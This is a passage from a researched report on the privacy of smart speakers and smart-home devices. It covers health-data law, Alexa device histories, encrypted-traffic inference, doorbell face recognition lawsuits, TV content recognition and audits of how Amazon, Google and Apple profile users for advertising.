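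The act exempts data that HIPAA already covers. It protects Washington residents and people whose health data a company collects in the state, and it defines "collect" to include processing. Since Amazon has its headquarters in Seattle, some customers who live elsewhere might be able to claim the act's protection. People can sue under the act and can also complain to the state's attorney general.

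### How EU law treats health data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organizations from processing data about a person's health unless a specific exception applies. Because the rule depends on the type of data, it applies equally to a hospital, a speaker manufacturer and the developer of a skill. For an assistant, the most likely exception is explicit consent, which requires a clear statement from the user. Leaving a default setting unchanged is not enough. A hospital can also use other exceptions.

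The EU's highest court interprets health data broadly. In a 2024 case about Lindenapotheke, a German pharmacy that sold pharmacy-only medicines through Amazon's marketplace, the court held that customers' names, delivery addresses and order details were health data. This applied even if the medicine needed no prescription or the customer might have been buying it for someone else.

Consent is particularly difficult when a device is in a shared room. The account holder may agree to let an assistant process health data, but can't give explicit consent for a guest who mentions chemotherapy while the Echo is recording. The provider might never notice that it has this data, which reduces the practical risk to the guest, but the recording still exists.

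### The household's health row

The household's corrected list has five types of data for advice on sleeping better.

| Data type | What the advice requires | What Amazon may hold | How the household can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health information | The problem, in general terms | The question and answer, and any notes, attachments or medicine reminders | Ask a general question, and leave names and diagnoses out of notes and reminders |
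| Voice | The spoken question, until Alexa answers | The recording and transcript | Delete them, or set automatic deletion |
| Account information | None for general advice | The account to which Amazon ties the question | No option on the Echo; read about sleep on a website without signing in |
| Daily routine | None for general advice; usual sleeping hours for a personal plan | Alarms, routines and signs of when people are active | Give the hours in the question instead of linking a sleep tracker |
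| Preference | None | Details from earlier conversations | Delete saved notes and past chats, though Amazon may keep some details |

If the advice doesn't help, the person may need to see a doctor. They would probably tell the doctor much more than they told Alexa, but HIPAA would cover the doctor's record of the visit.

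## Lights, locks, thermostats and cameras: daily routine and home layout

Amazon can learn when a lamp connected to Alexa goes on and off, even on days when nobody asks Alexa to control it. A single request to turn off the lamp reveals almost nothing about the person who makes it, but a few weeks of on and off times can show when a household gets up, goes out and goes to bed.

### Linking a lamp to Alexa

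To control a lamp with Alexa, someone must first connect the two, often through a smart home skill that links the customer's Amazon account to an account with the lamp's manufacturer. A spoken command to turn off the lamp then goes from the Echo to Amazon, then to the manufacturer, and finally to the lamp, even if the lamp is ten feet from the person who spoke, so both companies can record that it was turned off.

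Some lamps connect directly to an Echo by Bluetooth, wifi or Zigbee, a short-range radio standard for home devices. Commands can then bypass the manufacturer's server, but Amazon's servers normally still have to interpret the speech.

Some new devices connect to Alexa automatically. With a feature called Device Discovery, an Echo can also detect a compatible device that broadcasts its presence on the home wifi, and Alexa then offers to connect it. Amazon may therefore learn that a household owns a device before anyone decides to link it.

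### Why Alexa tracks the wall switch

Once a device is linked to Alexa, Amazon may receive its type, name, features, status and usage history, even when nobody uses Alexa to control it. Without status updates from the device, Alexa would give the wrong answer to "Is the lamp on?" after someone had used the switch.

How much Amazon learns from a light switch depends on the hardware. A connected wall switch can report every press. An ordinary switch cuts the power to a smart bulb, so the bulb can't report anything. Its disappearance from the network still suggests that somebody turned it off.

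To say whether a lamp is on, Alexa needs its current state but not last month's. Alexa could also check the lamp only when someone asks. This might make the answer slower, and the Alexa app would have to contact each device before showing whether it was on. Those drawbacks seem minor for a lamp, but some people would want an immediate alert if their front door unlocked while they were out.

### Usage history and Hunches

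Amazon may keep the history of a smart-home device as well as its current state. Amazon says past use can help Alexa work out which device someone means when they forget its name, and that it improves suggestions for routines and Away Lighting, a feature that makes an empty home look occupied.

The Alexa app shows only the most recent 30 days of this history, but customers can request older records and charts of how they use certain devices. Even if a customer has Amazon delete the history automatically, the company may keep summaries of their habits.

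Amazon suggests using the history to understand how "members of your household" use the devices. A parent could check whether a teenager left the heating on all day, but a suspicious partner could also use it to see when someone came home. Neither needs to install anything or ask Amazon for help.

To save a little electricity by turning off a forgotten lamp, Alexa's Hunches feature first has to estimate whether everyone is out. That estimate is much more sensitive information than whether the lamp is on.

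### Floor plans and presence detection

A customer can give Amazon a map of their home with Map View, which shows connected devices on a virtual floor plan. They walk through the rooms with a compatible phone or tablet, and Amazon's software creates the plan from camera and other sensor data. They can then correct the plan and place each device on it. Amazon doesn't say in its FAQs whether the sensor data is processed on the customer's device or on Amazon's servers.

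A floor plan shows a home's size and number of rooms. Combined with device names, it can also show which room is the baby's. Turning off a lamp that has its own name requires none of this information.

Some Echo models detect whether someone is near by emitting ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear, and using their microphones to pick up the reflections, which change when someone moves. Amazon enables this capability by default, but an Echo emits ultrasound only when a feature that depends on motion is on, such as a routine that turns on the lights when someone enters a room. Such a feature may also be on by default, so a customer may never have chosen it.

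The table shows what several of these features process on the device and what they send, according to Amazon.

| Feature | What the Echo processes itself | What goes to Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Presence detection | Ultrasound and, in some cases, wifi signals | A signal that someone is present or near |
| Camera events | Images of the surroundings | Events, such as a person nearby or facing the camera |
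| Visual ID | The face of a person in view | A signal that lets Alexa show that person's reminders or news |
| Echo Show 10's turning screen | Microphone and camera input, to follow the user | No images or video |
| Live View | No local-only option | Live video, for members of the household who check in remotely |

The first three features keep pictures and sound at home, but a series of timestamped signals is enough to show when someone is usually in the kitchen. Pressing the Echo's microphone button stops presence detection, but it also stops Alexa from hearing requests.

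Live View is different because its purpose is to send video. It is on by default on certain Echo devices with cameras, and may work even when Drop In is off. Someone who turned off Drop In to keep relatives from looking into the kitchen may want to check this setting too.

### What a week of device records reveals

Suppose the household adds a connected lock and thermostat to its lamp. The times below are invented, and use the 24-hour clock.

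| Day | Heating up | Front door | Lamp on | Heating down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 6:41 | Locked 8:05, unlocked 17:48 | 18:10–22:52 | 22:58 |
| Tuesday | 6:38 | Locked 8:02, unlocked 17:55 | 18:05–22:47 | 22:50 |
| Wednesday | 6:44 | Locked 8:07, unlocked 17:40 | 18:02–23:01 | 23:04 |
| Thursday | 6:40 | Locked 8:04, unlocked 17:51 | 18:08–22:55 | 22:59 |
| Friday | 6:42 | Locked 8:06, unlocked 17:45 and 19:32 | 18:04–1:12 | 1:15 |
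| Saturday | 8:55 | Unlocked 10:30, locked 11:20 | 18:30–22:40 | 11:16, to 55°F |
| Sunday | 19:08 | Unlocked 19:05 | 19:15–22:49 | 22:53 |

Someone appears to get up at around 6:40 on weekdays. This is fairly certain because the time when the thermostat setting changes varies by a few minutes, as it would if a person turned the dial. A scheduled thermostat would probably change at exactly the same time each day, which would show when the household planned to get up but not whether anyone did.

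The last person seems to go to bed around 11 on most nights. The lamp goes off, and someone turns down the heating three to six minutes later. Both changes together are stronger evidence than the lamp alone, but they don't show when that person falls asleep or when anyone else goes to bed.

The home could be empty from about 8 a.m. to 5:45 p.m. on weekdays, but this is only moderately certain. The lock shows that somebody probably left, but another person might have worked at the kitchen table all day without changing the record. A single request to the Echo at noon would show that someone was there.

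The weekend absence is more certain. Someone turned the heating down to 55°F on Saturday morning and locked the door four minutes later, and nobody unlocked it for almost 32 hours. The lamp was on that evening, so a burglar watching from the street might believe that someone was home, but Amazon would know if Away Lighting, rather than a person, had switched it on.

The weakest inference is that a guest stayed overnight on Friday. Somebody unlocked the door at 7:32 p.m., the lamp stayed on past 1 a.m., and the door opened again at 10:30 the next morning. A friend may have stayed over, but a resident could also have had a pizza delivered, watched a long film, and gone out to buy bread in the morning.

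This pattern is weak evidence of an overnight guest. Suppose the household has a guest on 1 Friday in 10, and the pattern appears on 60% of nights with a guest and 10% of nights without one. In 100 Fridays, the pattern would appear on 6 nights with a guest and 9 without, so only 40% of the nights with the pattern would have a guest.

How certain someone needs to be depends on what they want to do. A good guess about the working day may be enough for a burglar. A jealous ex-partner might treat the guess about Friday night as a fact, and the household would have no easy way to prove it wrong.

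### What a neighbor can learn from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the contents of a device's messages, but usually not their timing, size or sender. These details can reveal activity in a home. In 2016, Apthorpe and colleagues showed that an internet provider could infer what types of devices a customer owned. In 2020, a method called Peek-a-Boo used wifi, Bluetooth and Zigbee traffic to infer device states and people's activities.

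Those earlier attacks required considerable skill. They typically relied on machine learning and recordings from similar devices, and researchers tested many of them in controlled settings. For example, *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025) describes IoTBeholder, a habit-inference system that researchers tested on 23 devices in a laboratory. The survey also covers TrafficSpy, which looks for habits in traffic sent through a VPN, a service that adds another layer of encryption to all of a home's traffic.

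Roszeitis, Burgiel and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors*, tested whether someone with ordinary computing skills could do something similar. With the residents' consent, they monitored a five-room apartment for three weeks without decrypting any messages. They used free software, simple scripts and three small, cheap computers (Raspberry Pis) with wifi antennas.

The researchers first worked out which devices were in the home. Part of a device's network address often identifies its manufacturer, and some devices broadcast their model name over Bluetooth. The researchers identified all ten of the residents' devices at least broadly, for example as a smart device from a particular company.

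The researchers then looked at how much data each device sent. A laptop and a television sent obvious bursts of data when someone used them. The researchers also estimated the direction of six stationary devices by comparing the strength of each signal at the three antennas, and got four right. They tracked the resident's phone in the same way, which showed roughly when the resident moved between parts of the apartment.

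Together, these clues revealed working hours, regular absences and likely sleeping times. When two guests stayed overnight, their phones joined the network at about 9 and 10 p.m. and left shortly before noon. One guest's phone became active at 4 a.m., so the researchers inferred that the guest woke then. This is much weaker evidence than the arrival times, since a phone can also become active on its own to install an update.

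The simple method could not tell whether light bulbs were on or off. The bulbs and other fixed devices mainly helped the researchers guess what each room was for. The phone was the most revealing device, so much of the routine would still have been visible without any smart bulbs in this apartment.

The attack was probably easier in the experiment than it would be for a real neighbor, because the antennas were in the apartment's own living room. The researchers acknowledge that walls between apartments could weaken the signals more. They studied only one home and gave no overall accuracy rate, so although the experiment shows that a fairly unskilled person can sometimes carry out the attack, it doesn't show how often they would succeed.

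Burgiel's thesis on the same experiment, also titled *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2025), notes that phones may broadcast the names of wifi networks they have used before, which can help fill gaps in a person's weekly schedule. For instance, a phone looking for a university's network may belong to a student.

The most serious problem appeared during setup, when the apps for some new devices sent the home's wifi name and password without encryption. Someone recording at that moment could have joined the network, which is much worse than watching its traffic from outside. Setup is brief, but an attacker could catch it by leaving a recorder running.

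### Thermostat and electricity records

A company that receives thermostat readings doesn't need to guess from encrypted traffic. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026) used data that customers of the thermostat manufacturer Ecobee had donated for research. The records included readings at five-minute intervals (up to 288 a day), the customer's city, the number of people in the home, and the home's size, age and number of floors.

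The researchers used the settings to study how households responded to an emergency request to save energy, but the same settings could help show when people were at home. The household details could also help someone identify whose record it is, especially in a small town with only one large, old house where seven people live.

Electricity use can reveal activity even in a home whose only smart device is the meter. *Dataset on residential electricity load profiles in Switzerland* (2026) contains readings taken every 15 minutes. A 10-watt lamp uses 0.0025 kilowatt-hours in 15 minutes, while a 2-kilowatt kettle that runs for three minutes uses 40 times as much. Someone looking at such readings might therefore notice when a household makes breakfast, but could easily miss when it turns on a living room lamp.

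As an unusual precaution, the Swiss researchers removed all data from the year a home installed solar panels. Anyone can see when panels appear on a roof, and the meter shows when a home starts sending power to the grid, so matching the two dates could identify the home behind a nameless record.

Neither source measures how accurately someone could infer when a home is empty.

### Cameras that recognize faces

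A video doorbell collects data about the people who live in the home and about couriers, neighbors and anyone else who comes close enough. Police may seek the footage. Some cameras can now identify people automatically, whereas until recently the owner usually had to watch a recording to find out who was in it.

Ring, Amazon's home security company, calls its facial recognition feature Familiar Faces, and Google Nest calls its version familiar face detection. The software turns a face into a set of numbers, often called a faceprint, and compares it with stored faceprints. The owner can name a face and receive an alert when that person returns.

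This is useful for someone who wants to know that a child is home from school but doesn't want an alert for every passing neighbor. The owner doesn't need it to see who is at the door, since they can look at the video.

Ring (2025) told EFF that face recognition happens "in the cloud, not on the device". It also said that it encrypts the data and that users can delete a face profile at any time. The user is the camera's owner, so a courier cannot delete a profile of their own face.

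Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature* reports that Ring leaves facial recognition off by default and doesn't offer it in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, because of local biometric privacy laws. Ring deletes an unnamed profile after 30 days without recognizing the face, and any profile after 180 days. The 30-day limit suits a stranger who comes once, but it may never run out for a courier who delivers to the same door every week.

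Google's system also uses signals such as body size and clothing color to help identify people whose faces are hidden, according to a Google explanation cited in *Doorbell Cameras in Court* (2026), a note by the law firm Baird Holm. Turning away from the camera may not be enough to avoid being recognized. Hall (2026) had reported a month earlier, in *Google Home cameras will soon recognise you through your fashion sense*, that this kind of recognition was coming.

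Camera owners bear much of the responsibility for other people's privacy. Google tells users to check local privacy laws before saving face data. According to *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025), Ring treats the owner as the "data controller", a legal term for whoever decides how and why to use personal data, and itself as working on the owner's behalf. Few owners are likely to ask every delivery driver for consent. The paper also warns that a company can add face recognition to cameras people already own, so a doorbell camera that a neighbor accepted as an ordinary one may later recognize her.

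### The lawsuits over passers-by

In June and July 2026, people who said that Nest cameras had scanned them without their consent began suing Google. Levine (2026), in *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces*, reports that a federal judge in California combined three of these proposed class actions on September 4 and gave the plaintiffs until October 19 to file a single new complaint. Plaintiffs in Virginia filed another, similar suit.

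The plaintiffs allege that once an owner turns on the feature, the camera analyzes every face it sees, including children's. One complaint alleges that Google stores faceprints of people the owner hasn't named and doesn't disclose how long it keeps images of unfamiliar faces. It also argues that Google's decision not to offer the feature in Illinois, which has a strict biometric privacy law, suggests the company knew of the legal risk. As of early October, no court had found Google liable.

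A similar suit against Amazon and Ring, *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026), alleges that Ring scans "all guests and passersby" before sorting them into familiar and unfamiliar people. Some of this scanning is unavoidable, because software can't tell that a face is unfamiliar without comparing it with the stored ones. But the camera could then discard the measurements of anyone who didn't match. Keeping a profile of a stranger's face for a month affects that person's privacy much more than measuring it for a moment.

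SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026), citing the technology site CNET, reports that the companies said the data is protected and stays on the device. For Ring, the claim that the data stays on the device conflicts with the company's own statement to EFF, which is better evidence.

In September, Amazon and Ring asked the court to dismiss a biometric privacy lawsuit over Familiar Faces. They argued that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Ring had processed their faces, and that the plaintiffs couldn't use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers hadn't authorized (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*).

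The first argument has some force because the feature is optional, so walking past a Ring doorbell doesn't prove that the owner turned it on. But a passer-by normally can't find out. One of the plaintiffs suing Google complains that she had no way to identify which cameras had scanned her. If courts require plaintiffs to prove at the start of a case that the feature was on, the lack of notice they object to could also prevent them from suing.

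### Televisions that identify what is on screen

Televisions can collect a record of a household's interests and evening routine. Many use automatic content recognition, which identifies what is on the screen. Amazon says the version on its Fire TV system samples sound or pixels, turns the samples into a digital fingerprint and looks for a match in a database of shows, films and advertisements. This can work even if the picture comes from a cable box or games console, so choosing a different streaming device doesn't necessarily avoid it.

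On May 6, 2026, two Fire TV users sued Amazon in a proposed class action. They accuse the company of recording "every image, frame, and sound", along with each pause and rewind, and selling advertising based on the resulting profiles, according to Levine's *Amazon Fire TV Privacy Class Action Lawsuit (2026)*. They say this breaks the Video Privacy Protection Act, a 1988 US law that limits when companies can disclose what people watch, because Amazon didn't get the separate consent the law requires.

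Amazon hadn't answered the allegations in court by June 20. Its public description is narrower than the complaint, but it says it uses viewing data for recommendations and advertising. Owners can turn the recognition off in a setting. The dispute is therefore about both how much Amazon collects and whether people who never found that setting agreed to the collection.

A television can show a film without recognizing it. Recognition can help it recommend similar films, but a household that chooses its own films loses little by turning recognition off.

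### Controlling the lamp without Amazon's servers

The household could control its lamp with a local controller, a small computer in the home that sends commands directly to connected devices. The table compares this with ordinary control through Alexa, assuming that neither the local controller nor the lamp sends data to an outside company.

| | Through Amazon's servers | Through a local controller |
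|---|---|---|
| Record of the lamp's use | Amazon, and often the manufacturer | The controller, if it keeps one |
| During an internet outage | Limited commands on some Echo devices | Still works |
| Control from outside the home | Available through the Alexa app | Requires a secure connection that the household sets up |
| Spoken requests | Alexa understands many ways of asking | Depends on the software, and may require exact phrases |
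| Automatic suggestions | Hunches | Rules that someone writes, unless the software learns them |
| Maintenance | Mostly Amazon and the manufacturer | The household |

People seem to care whether data leaves the home. In a survey of 412 people in China, Zhang and colleagues found that perceived privacy risk rose sharply when data left the home network for the internet, and again when it reached third parties. But the survey left out device control, so it doesn't show how people feel about records of their lamp use. It also measured perceived risk, which may differ from the actual risk.

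Local control mainly protects against companies and anyone who obtains data from them. It doesn't hide the lamp's radio signals from someone next door, and it doesn't help much if another person in the household controls the computer and reads its history.

For people who can't easily reach a switch, Alexa's ability to understand an imprecise request may be worth much more than the privacy they would gain by giving it up. Alexa's Local Voice Control is only a partial compromise, since the recordings still reach Amazon later. A household that just wants the lamp to go off at 11 can use a plug-in timer.

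### The household's light row

The household's corrected list has ten types of data for turning off the lamp.

| Data type | What the command requires | What Amazon may hold | How the household can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device information | Which lamp to control and how to reach it | The lamp's type, name, features and status | Give it a plain name, without a person's name |
| Voice | The spoken command, until Alexa carries it out | The recording and transcript | Delete them, or use the switch |
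| Account information | None for the lamp itself; Amazon requires an account | The account to which Amazon ties the lamp and the command | No option while Alexa controls the lamp |
| Lightness | None to turn it off; the current brightness to dim it by half | The lamp's brightness, as part of its status | Use a lamp without a dimmer |
| History | None | Times when the lamp went on and off, including without Alexa | Delete the device history |
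| Daily routine | None | Patterns in the lamp's use | Turn off Hunches, which stops the suggestions but not all collection |
| Preference | None | Habits that Alexa uses to suggest routines | Turn off Hunches |
| Location | None | A phone's position, if the app has permission | Turn off the phone permission |
| Home layout | None | A floor plan, if someone has made one | Don't use Map View, or delete the plan |
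| Device layout | None if the lamp has its own name | The lamp's place on the floor plan | Leave the lamp off the plan |

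## Testing what is collected and how it shapes advertising profiles

Most of what the household knows about its data comes from Amazon's own documents. A company can leave practices out of its policies or reserve the right to do things it never does. Researchers have four main ways to check what a company actually does.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Read the policy | What the company allows itself to do | What it does in practice |
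| Request one's own data | Records and labels that the company links to the account | Anything the company leaves out or stores without the account |
| Record network traffic | Which servers a device contacts, when, and how much data it sends | Usually the content, or what happens to the data afterwards |
| Train test accounts with invented personas | Whether a difference in behavior changes the labels or ads | How the company produced the change |

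The second method is to request one's data from the company, which needs no technical skill. Privacy laws in the EU and California require companies to provide it, but the response may take days or weeks and may arrive before the company has finished building a profile.

Recording traffic is harder. An Echo encrypts what it sends, so someone monitoring the home network might see it contact an advertising company without learning what that company received. They also can't see what Amazon passes on from its own servers. Magid read the contents of Siri's messages on a Mac, but researchers have much less access to a smart speaker.

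The last method is a controlled experiment. Researchers give one account an invented interest, such as fashion, leave a control account alone, and compare the two. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), an audit of AI assistants that run in web browsers, found that after a series of searches, the answers of one assistant, Sider, reflected the test user's location, age, gender, wealth and interests. But Sider's answers also matched the user's age and interests with the control account, so only the results for location, gender and wealth are evidence that it used the searches.

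### Ten Echos and 450 skills

Umar Iqbal, who criticized the end of the Echo's local option, had earlier led a study of Alexa that combined all four methods. In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2023), Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues set up ten Echos, each with its own Amazon account and internet address. They gave nine of them a persona with one interest, such as fashion, dating, religion or health. On each of these, they installed the 50 most-reviewed skills in the matching category and used a computer voice to speak the commands their developers suggested. The tenth Echo was the control and had no skills.

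The researchers routed all the Echos' traffic through a Raspberry Pi. Of the 450 skills, 446 contacted Amazon and the other four failed to load. Only 31 contacted a company other than Amazon or the skill's developer. Some of these companies, such as Megaphone and Podtrac, specialize in audio advertising and tracking. Amazon allowed only streaming skills to play ads, but six non-streaming skills contacted advertising and tracking companies. The researchers heard no ads from these six and couldn't work out why they needed the connection.

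Traffic recorded at a home router doesn't include the requests Amazon forwards to skill developers, so the small number of outside companies may be an undercount.

The developers' privacy policies didn't provide the missing information. Fewer than half of the skills linked to a policy, and only 188 of the links worked. Of the policies behind those links, 129 didn't mention Alexa or Amazon.

The researchers also asked Amazon for each account's data three times. Amazon had assigned advertising interests to three of the nine personas. Some interests were obvious, such as "Fashion" for the fashion persona, but others were odd, such as "DIY & Tools" for the health persona and "Pet Supplies", which Amazon later assigned to the smart-home persona. For several accounts, including the control, Amazon's later replies contained no file of advertising interests, so the researchers couldn't tell whether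 Amazon had assigned those accounts no interests or had not sent them.

### What advertisers' bids can show

Many websites sell advertising space in automatic auctions held as a page loads. On some sites, the bids pass through the visitor's browser, where researchers can read them. Advertisers tend to bid more for a visitor they know something about, so a higher bid can be a sign that data about the visitor has reached the advertiser or someone acting for it.

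Iqbal and colleagues found 200 such websites and visited them repeatedly with browsers logged in to the personas' Amazon accounts. Installing skills alone made no clear difference to the bids, but after the researchers used them, the average bid for the fashion persona was about 2.6 times the control's. For six of the nine personas, bids were higher than the control's by a statistically significant margin.

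The finding that most personas attracted higher bids than the control is better supported than the paper's headline figure, that advertisers bid up to 30 times more for some personas. That figure compares the highest bids for the health persona with the control's average bid. The health persona's average was only about twice the control's, and it was one of the three personas for which the difference wasn't statistically significant.

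Even a reliable difference in bids is indirect evidence. Bids also depend on the website, the day and the advertiser's budget. The researchers reduced these effects by visiting the same sites at the same time with every persona, but they still couldn't see what an advertiser knew or who had supplied the information. Amazon could have used its own records to place an ad without sharing them.

The researchers looked for signs of data sharing by comparing advertisers that matched their browser identifiers with Amazon's against those that didn't. They found 41 such partners, which also matched identifiers with 247 other companies. The partners bid more on average than non-partners for most personas. But their average was also about three times higher for the control, which had no skills, so the gap may be unrelated to the Echo. The control's figures also call for caution, because the paper reports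 a median non-partner bid more than five times the mean, which is impossible unless some bids were negative.

The best evidence that Amazon used Alexa for advertising is the list of interests that Amazon itself supplied. The ads were weaker evidence. Only the health persona, which had a skill about essential oils, received an Amazon ad for essential oils. But only the religion persona received ads for Kindles and a wifi router, which had no apparent connection to its skills.

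When Iqbal and colleagues began their study, Amazon's Alexa policies didn't clearly disclose that the company used Alexa interactions to target ads. They report that Amazon updated two of its Alexa privacy pages to say so after they released a draft of the paper. The researchers studied records of which skills an account installed and used, which can reveal an interest in dating or religion without any audio. They did not find that Amazon chose ads from the recordings.

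### How Google labeled its users

Most people mainly use an assistant's built-in functions, not skills. *Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary requests to Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri led the companies to label their users. The researchers ran 1,171 experiments with 24,530 queries over 20 months. They counted each step with an account as an experiment, even checking a new account for labels, so there were fewer than 1,171 independent trials.

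The researchers created new accounts, each with its own phone number, and recorded one team member asking questions. A computer played the recordings to the assistants through ordinary speakers, one question a minute. In the largest round of tests, in summer 2024, each persona had ten accounts. If the expected label hadn't appeared after a week, the researchers asked a new set of questions, and they continued to check for four weeks.

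Google's My Ad Center page shows people some of the labels Google has given them. The researchers first created 200 Google accounts and left them unused for a week. Google labeled 195 of them as homeowners, 195 as not being parents, 194 as having a moderately high income and 92 as being in a relationship. Sixteen new accounts had no labels in spring 2023, so Google seems to have changed its practice. The researchers suggest that Google may have guessed the labels from the location of the internet address, but they couldn't confirm this.

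They then asked questions that should have resulted in a particular label, and typed the same questions into Google's website using other accounts. The table shows the share of accounts that received the right label.

| Persona | Spoken questions | Typed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Renter | 80% | 100% |
| Married | 70% | 80% |
| Advanced degree | 50% | 60% |
| Single | 30% | 60% |
| In a relationship | 10% | 60% |
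| Attending college | 0% | 60% |
| High school diploma | 0% | 20% |

For these seven labels, Google assigned the correct label to 34% of the accounts that used speech and 63% of those that used typing. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues give 48% for speech, but that average omits the two labels that no speech account received. Correct labels appeared after about 2 days on average for typing, compared with 18 for speech. Each figure comes from only five or ten accounts, so small differences between rows mean little, but typing did better in every row.

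Google kept labeling the accounts "not parents" even after weeks of questions about infants or teenagers, and it never changed its estimate of their income.

In Northeastern University's *Your voice assistant is profiling you*, David Choffnes, one of the researchers, said it was unclear whether Google used the labels to target ads. He also suggested that bad labels could benefit people who don't want companies to target them. That is true for someone who would rather not see ads for baby clothes, but it would be much less true if a company used the same labels to decide who sees job or apartment listings.

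### Amazon's labels and Apple's silence

Amazon's labels were far more predictable. The researchers tested seven interests, including fashion, toys and pet supplies. Asking Alexa general questions about these products never produced an interest label, but telling it to add them to a cart or list produced the right label for every account, after 7.7 days on average. A new account had no labels until somebody used it. The only demographic label the researchers found was gender, which appeared when a user had stated it.

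Adding the products on Amazon's website had the same effect in about the same time, so this kind of profile depended on what the customer wanted to buy, whether or not they used their voice. Of the household's five requests, only the order for batteries resembles the commands that led to labels.

These results differ somewhat from those of Iqbal and colleagues, who found that Amazon assigned interests to personas that had not shopped. Amazon may treat the use of a skill differently from a general question, or it may have changed its system between the studies. Both studies were limited to the interests that Amazon chose to disclose.

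Amazon's reply to a data request includes a list of interests it has inferred about the customer, a list of interests based on data from other companies, and a list of advertisers that count the customer as part of their audience. Someone in the household who wants to see its advertising profile should look for all three.

Apple returned no labels for any account. The researchers also linked some iPhones to new Google accounts to check whether Google was profiling people whose Siri questions it answered, and found no sign that it was. The paper concludes that Apple doesn't seem to profile people through Siri. Choffnes was more cautious in the interview with Northeastern University. Apple had said it held no data on the test accounts, so the researchers had nothing to examine and couldn't rule out profiling.

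This method is particularly weak for Siri. Apple doesn't tie Siri data to an account, so a search by account should find little, whatever Apple does with the data.

### Whether opting out worked

The researchers turned off personalized ads for 95 Google accounts, waited a week and turned them on again. Every demographic label had changed to "Not Enough Info", and the original labels didn't return over the next four weeks. Google also let users correct a single label or turn off one category, such as relationship status.

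The researchers opted out of Amazon's interest-based ads and deleted the personal information in its advertising system. The recommendations page then showed generic ads for the four weeks they watched it. Customers couldn't remove one wrong interest and keep the others. After the tests ended, Amazon introduced the About You page, where customers can remove individual entries.

So opting out worked, as far as anyone outside the companies could see. The tests can't show whether either company deleted the requests that led to the labels. They also covered only English and a single voice, and all the accounts shared an internet address, which might have led a company to connect them.

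### Amazon's current advertising rules

Amazon now says that some Alexa experiences, such as streaming music or news videos on an Echo Show, may contain interest-based ads. In its example, a customer who asks Alexa to order paper towels or suggest a recipe may then receive ads for cleaning products or cooking utensils. Asking for a recipe is a general question, the kind that produced no labels in 2024, so either Amazon has widened what it uses for advertising or the earlier tests missed some of it.

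Amazon also gives skill developers and content providers, such as radio services, a code called an Alexa Advertising ID. A developer can use it to recognize the same device again without knowing the customer's name. The ID is different for each developer and each device, so two developers can't combine their records just by comparing IDs. They could still combine them using the customer's email address if the customer had allowed both to receive it.

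There are three separate controls.

| Control | What it does | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off interest-based ads from Amazon on Alexa | Amazon stops basing its Alexa ads on the customer's interests | Other ads, personalized recommendations, and Amazon's ads in Amazon Music and on Fire TV, even when the customer uses them through Alexa |
| Turn off interest-based ads from third parties | Tells developers not to use the IDs for such ads or for advertising profiles | Developers still receive the IDs, for example to detect fraud or avoid repeating an ad |
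| Reset the Advertising IDs | Gives developers new codes | Developers may keep what they have already collected |

The second control depends on developers, who Amazon says are responsible for honoring the customer's choice. The customer has no easy way to check whether they do. The exception for Amazon Music is also easy to overlook. Someone who opts out on Alexa and then asks an Echo for a song from Amazon Music may still hear an ad based on their interests.

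Amazon's rules for its newest way of shopping are less clear. In November 2026, it began letting invited US customers order by texting Alexa for Shopping. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now*, notes that Amazon hasn't said whether the replies will contain ads.

### Guessing who someone is from ordinary questions

The persona studies looked for fixed labels such as "renter" or "pet supplies". A language model can use a whole conversation to make much broader guesses, including about things the user never mentioned.

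Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested this in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, using the complete ChatGPT histories that 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had agreed to share. The researchers used a language model to remove messages in which people stated facts such as their age, gender or religion. They then asked the same model to guess each person's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages.

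They scored the guesses by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses members of a group or wrongly includes others. The baseline in the table is the score for always guessing the largest group.

| Trait | Baseline | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The result for country is probably the least worrying. Many Brazilians wrote in Portuguese, which made their country easy to identify. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers removed place names before the test. If they didn't, a few mentions of Lagos would make Nigeria an easy guess. The result for gender is harder to dismiss. For most people whose gender the model got right, the first 5% of their messages was enough.

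The model relied heavily on stereotypes. It tended to classify users who asked about software as men, so it recognized only half of the women. It also tended to classify people with modern interests as young, and it identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. A grandmother who asked an assistant about 3D modeling software could easily be profiled as a young man.

*DAIQ* (2025) describes a similar problem with individual questions. Language models guessed traits of the person asking even when the question gave no information about those traits. They made similar guesses each time, which suggests fixed assumptions rather than chance. If another system stores such a guess, the user may have a profile that they can't see or correct.

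Zaman and Garimella also compared ChatGPT histories with the Google and YouTube histories of 212 of the Indian participants. The model predicted age and education most accurately from ChatGPT histories, income from Google searches, and religion from YouTube searches. A company that holds several of these records, as Google does, could infer each trait from the record that predicts it best.

An Echo's history often mixes everyone's requests at home. Like a shared purchase history, it should therefore reveal less about each person, unless the household uses voice ID.

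### Calendars, contacts and sensor logs

An assistant may also have access to a calendar and a contact list. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, built an app that collected calendar events, contacts, the current location and ten photos from the phones of 465 people in the United States. Language models then made five guesses about each person and explained them. One guess was that a person might be pregnant, based on a calendar entry for an ultrasound. Another was that someone belonged to a church, based on the organizations listed in their contacts.

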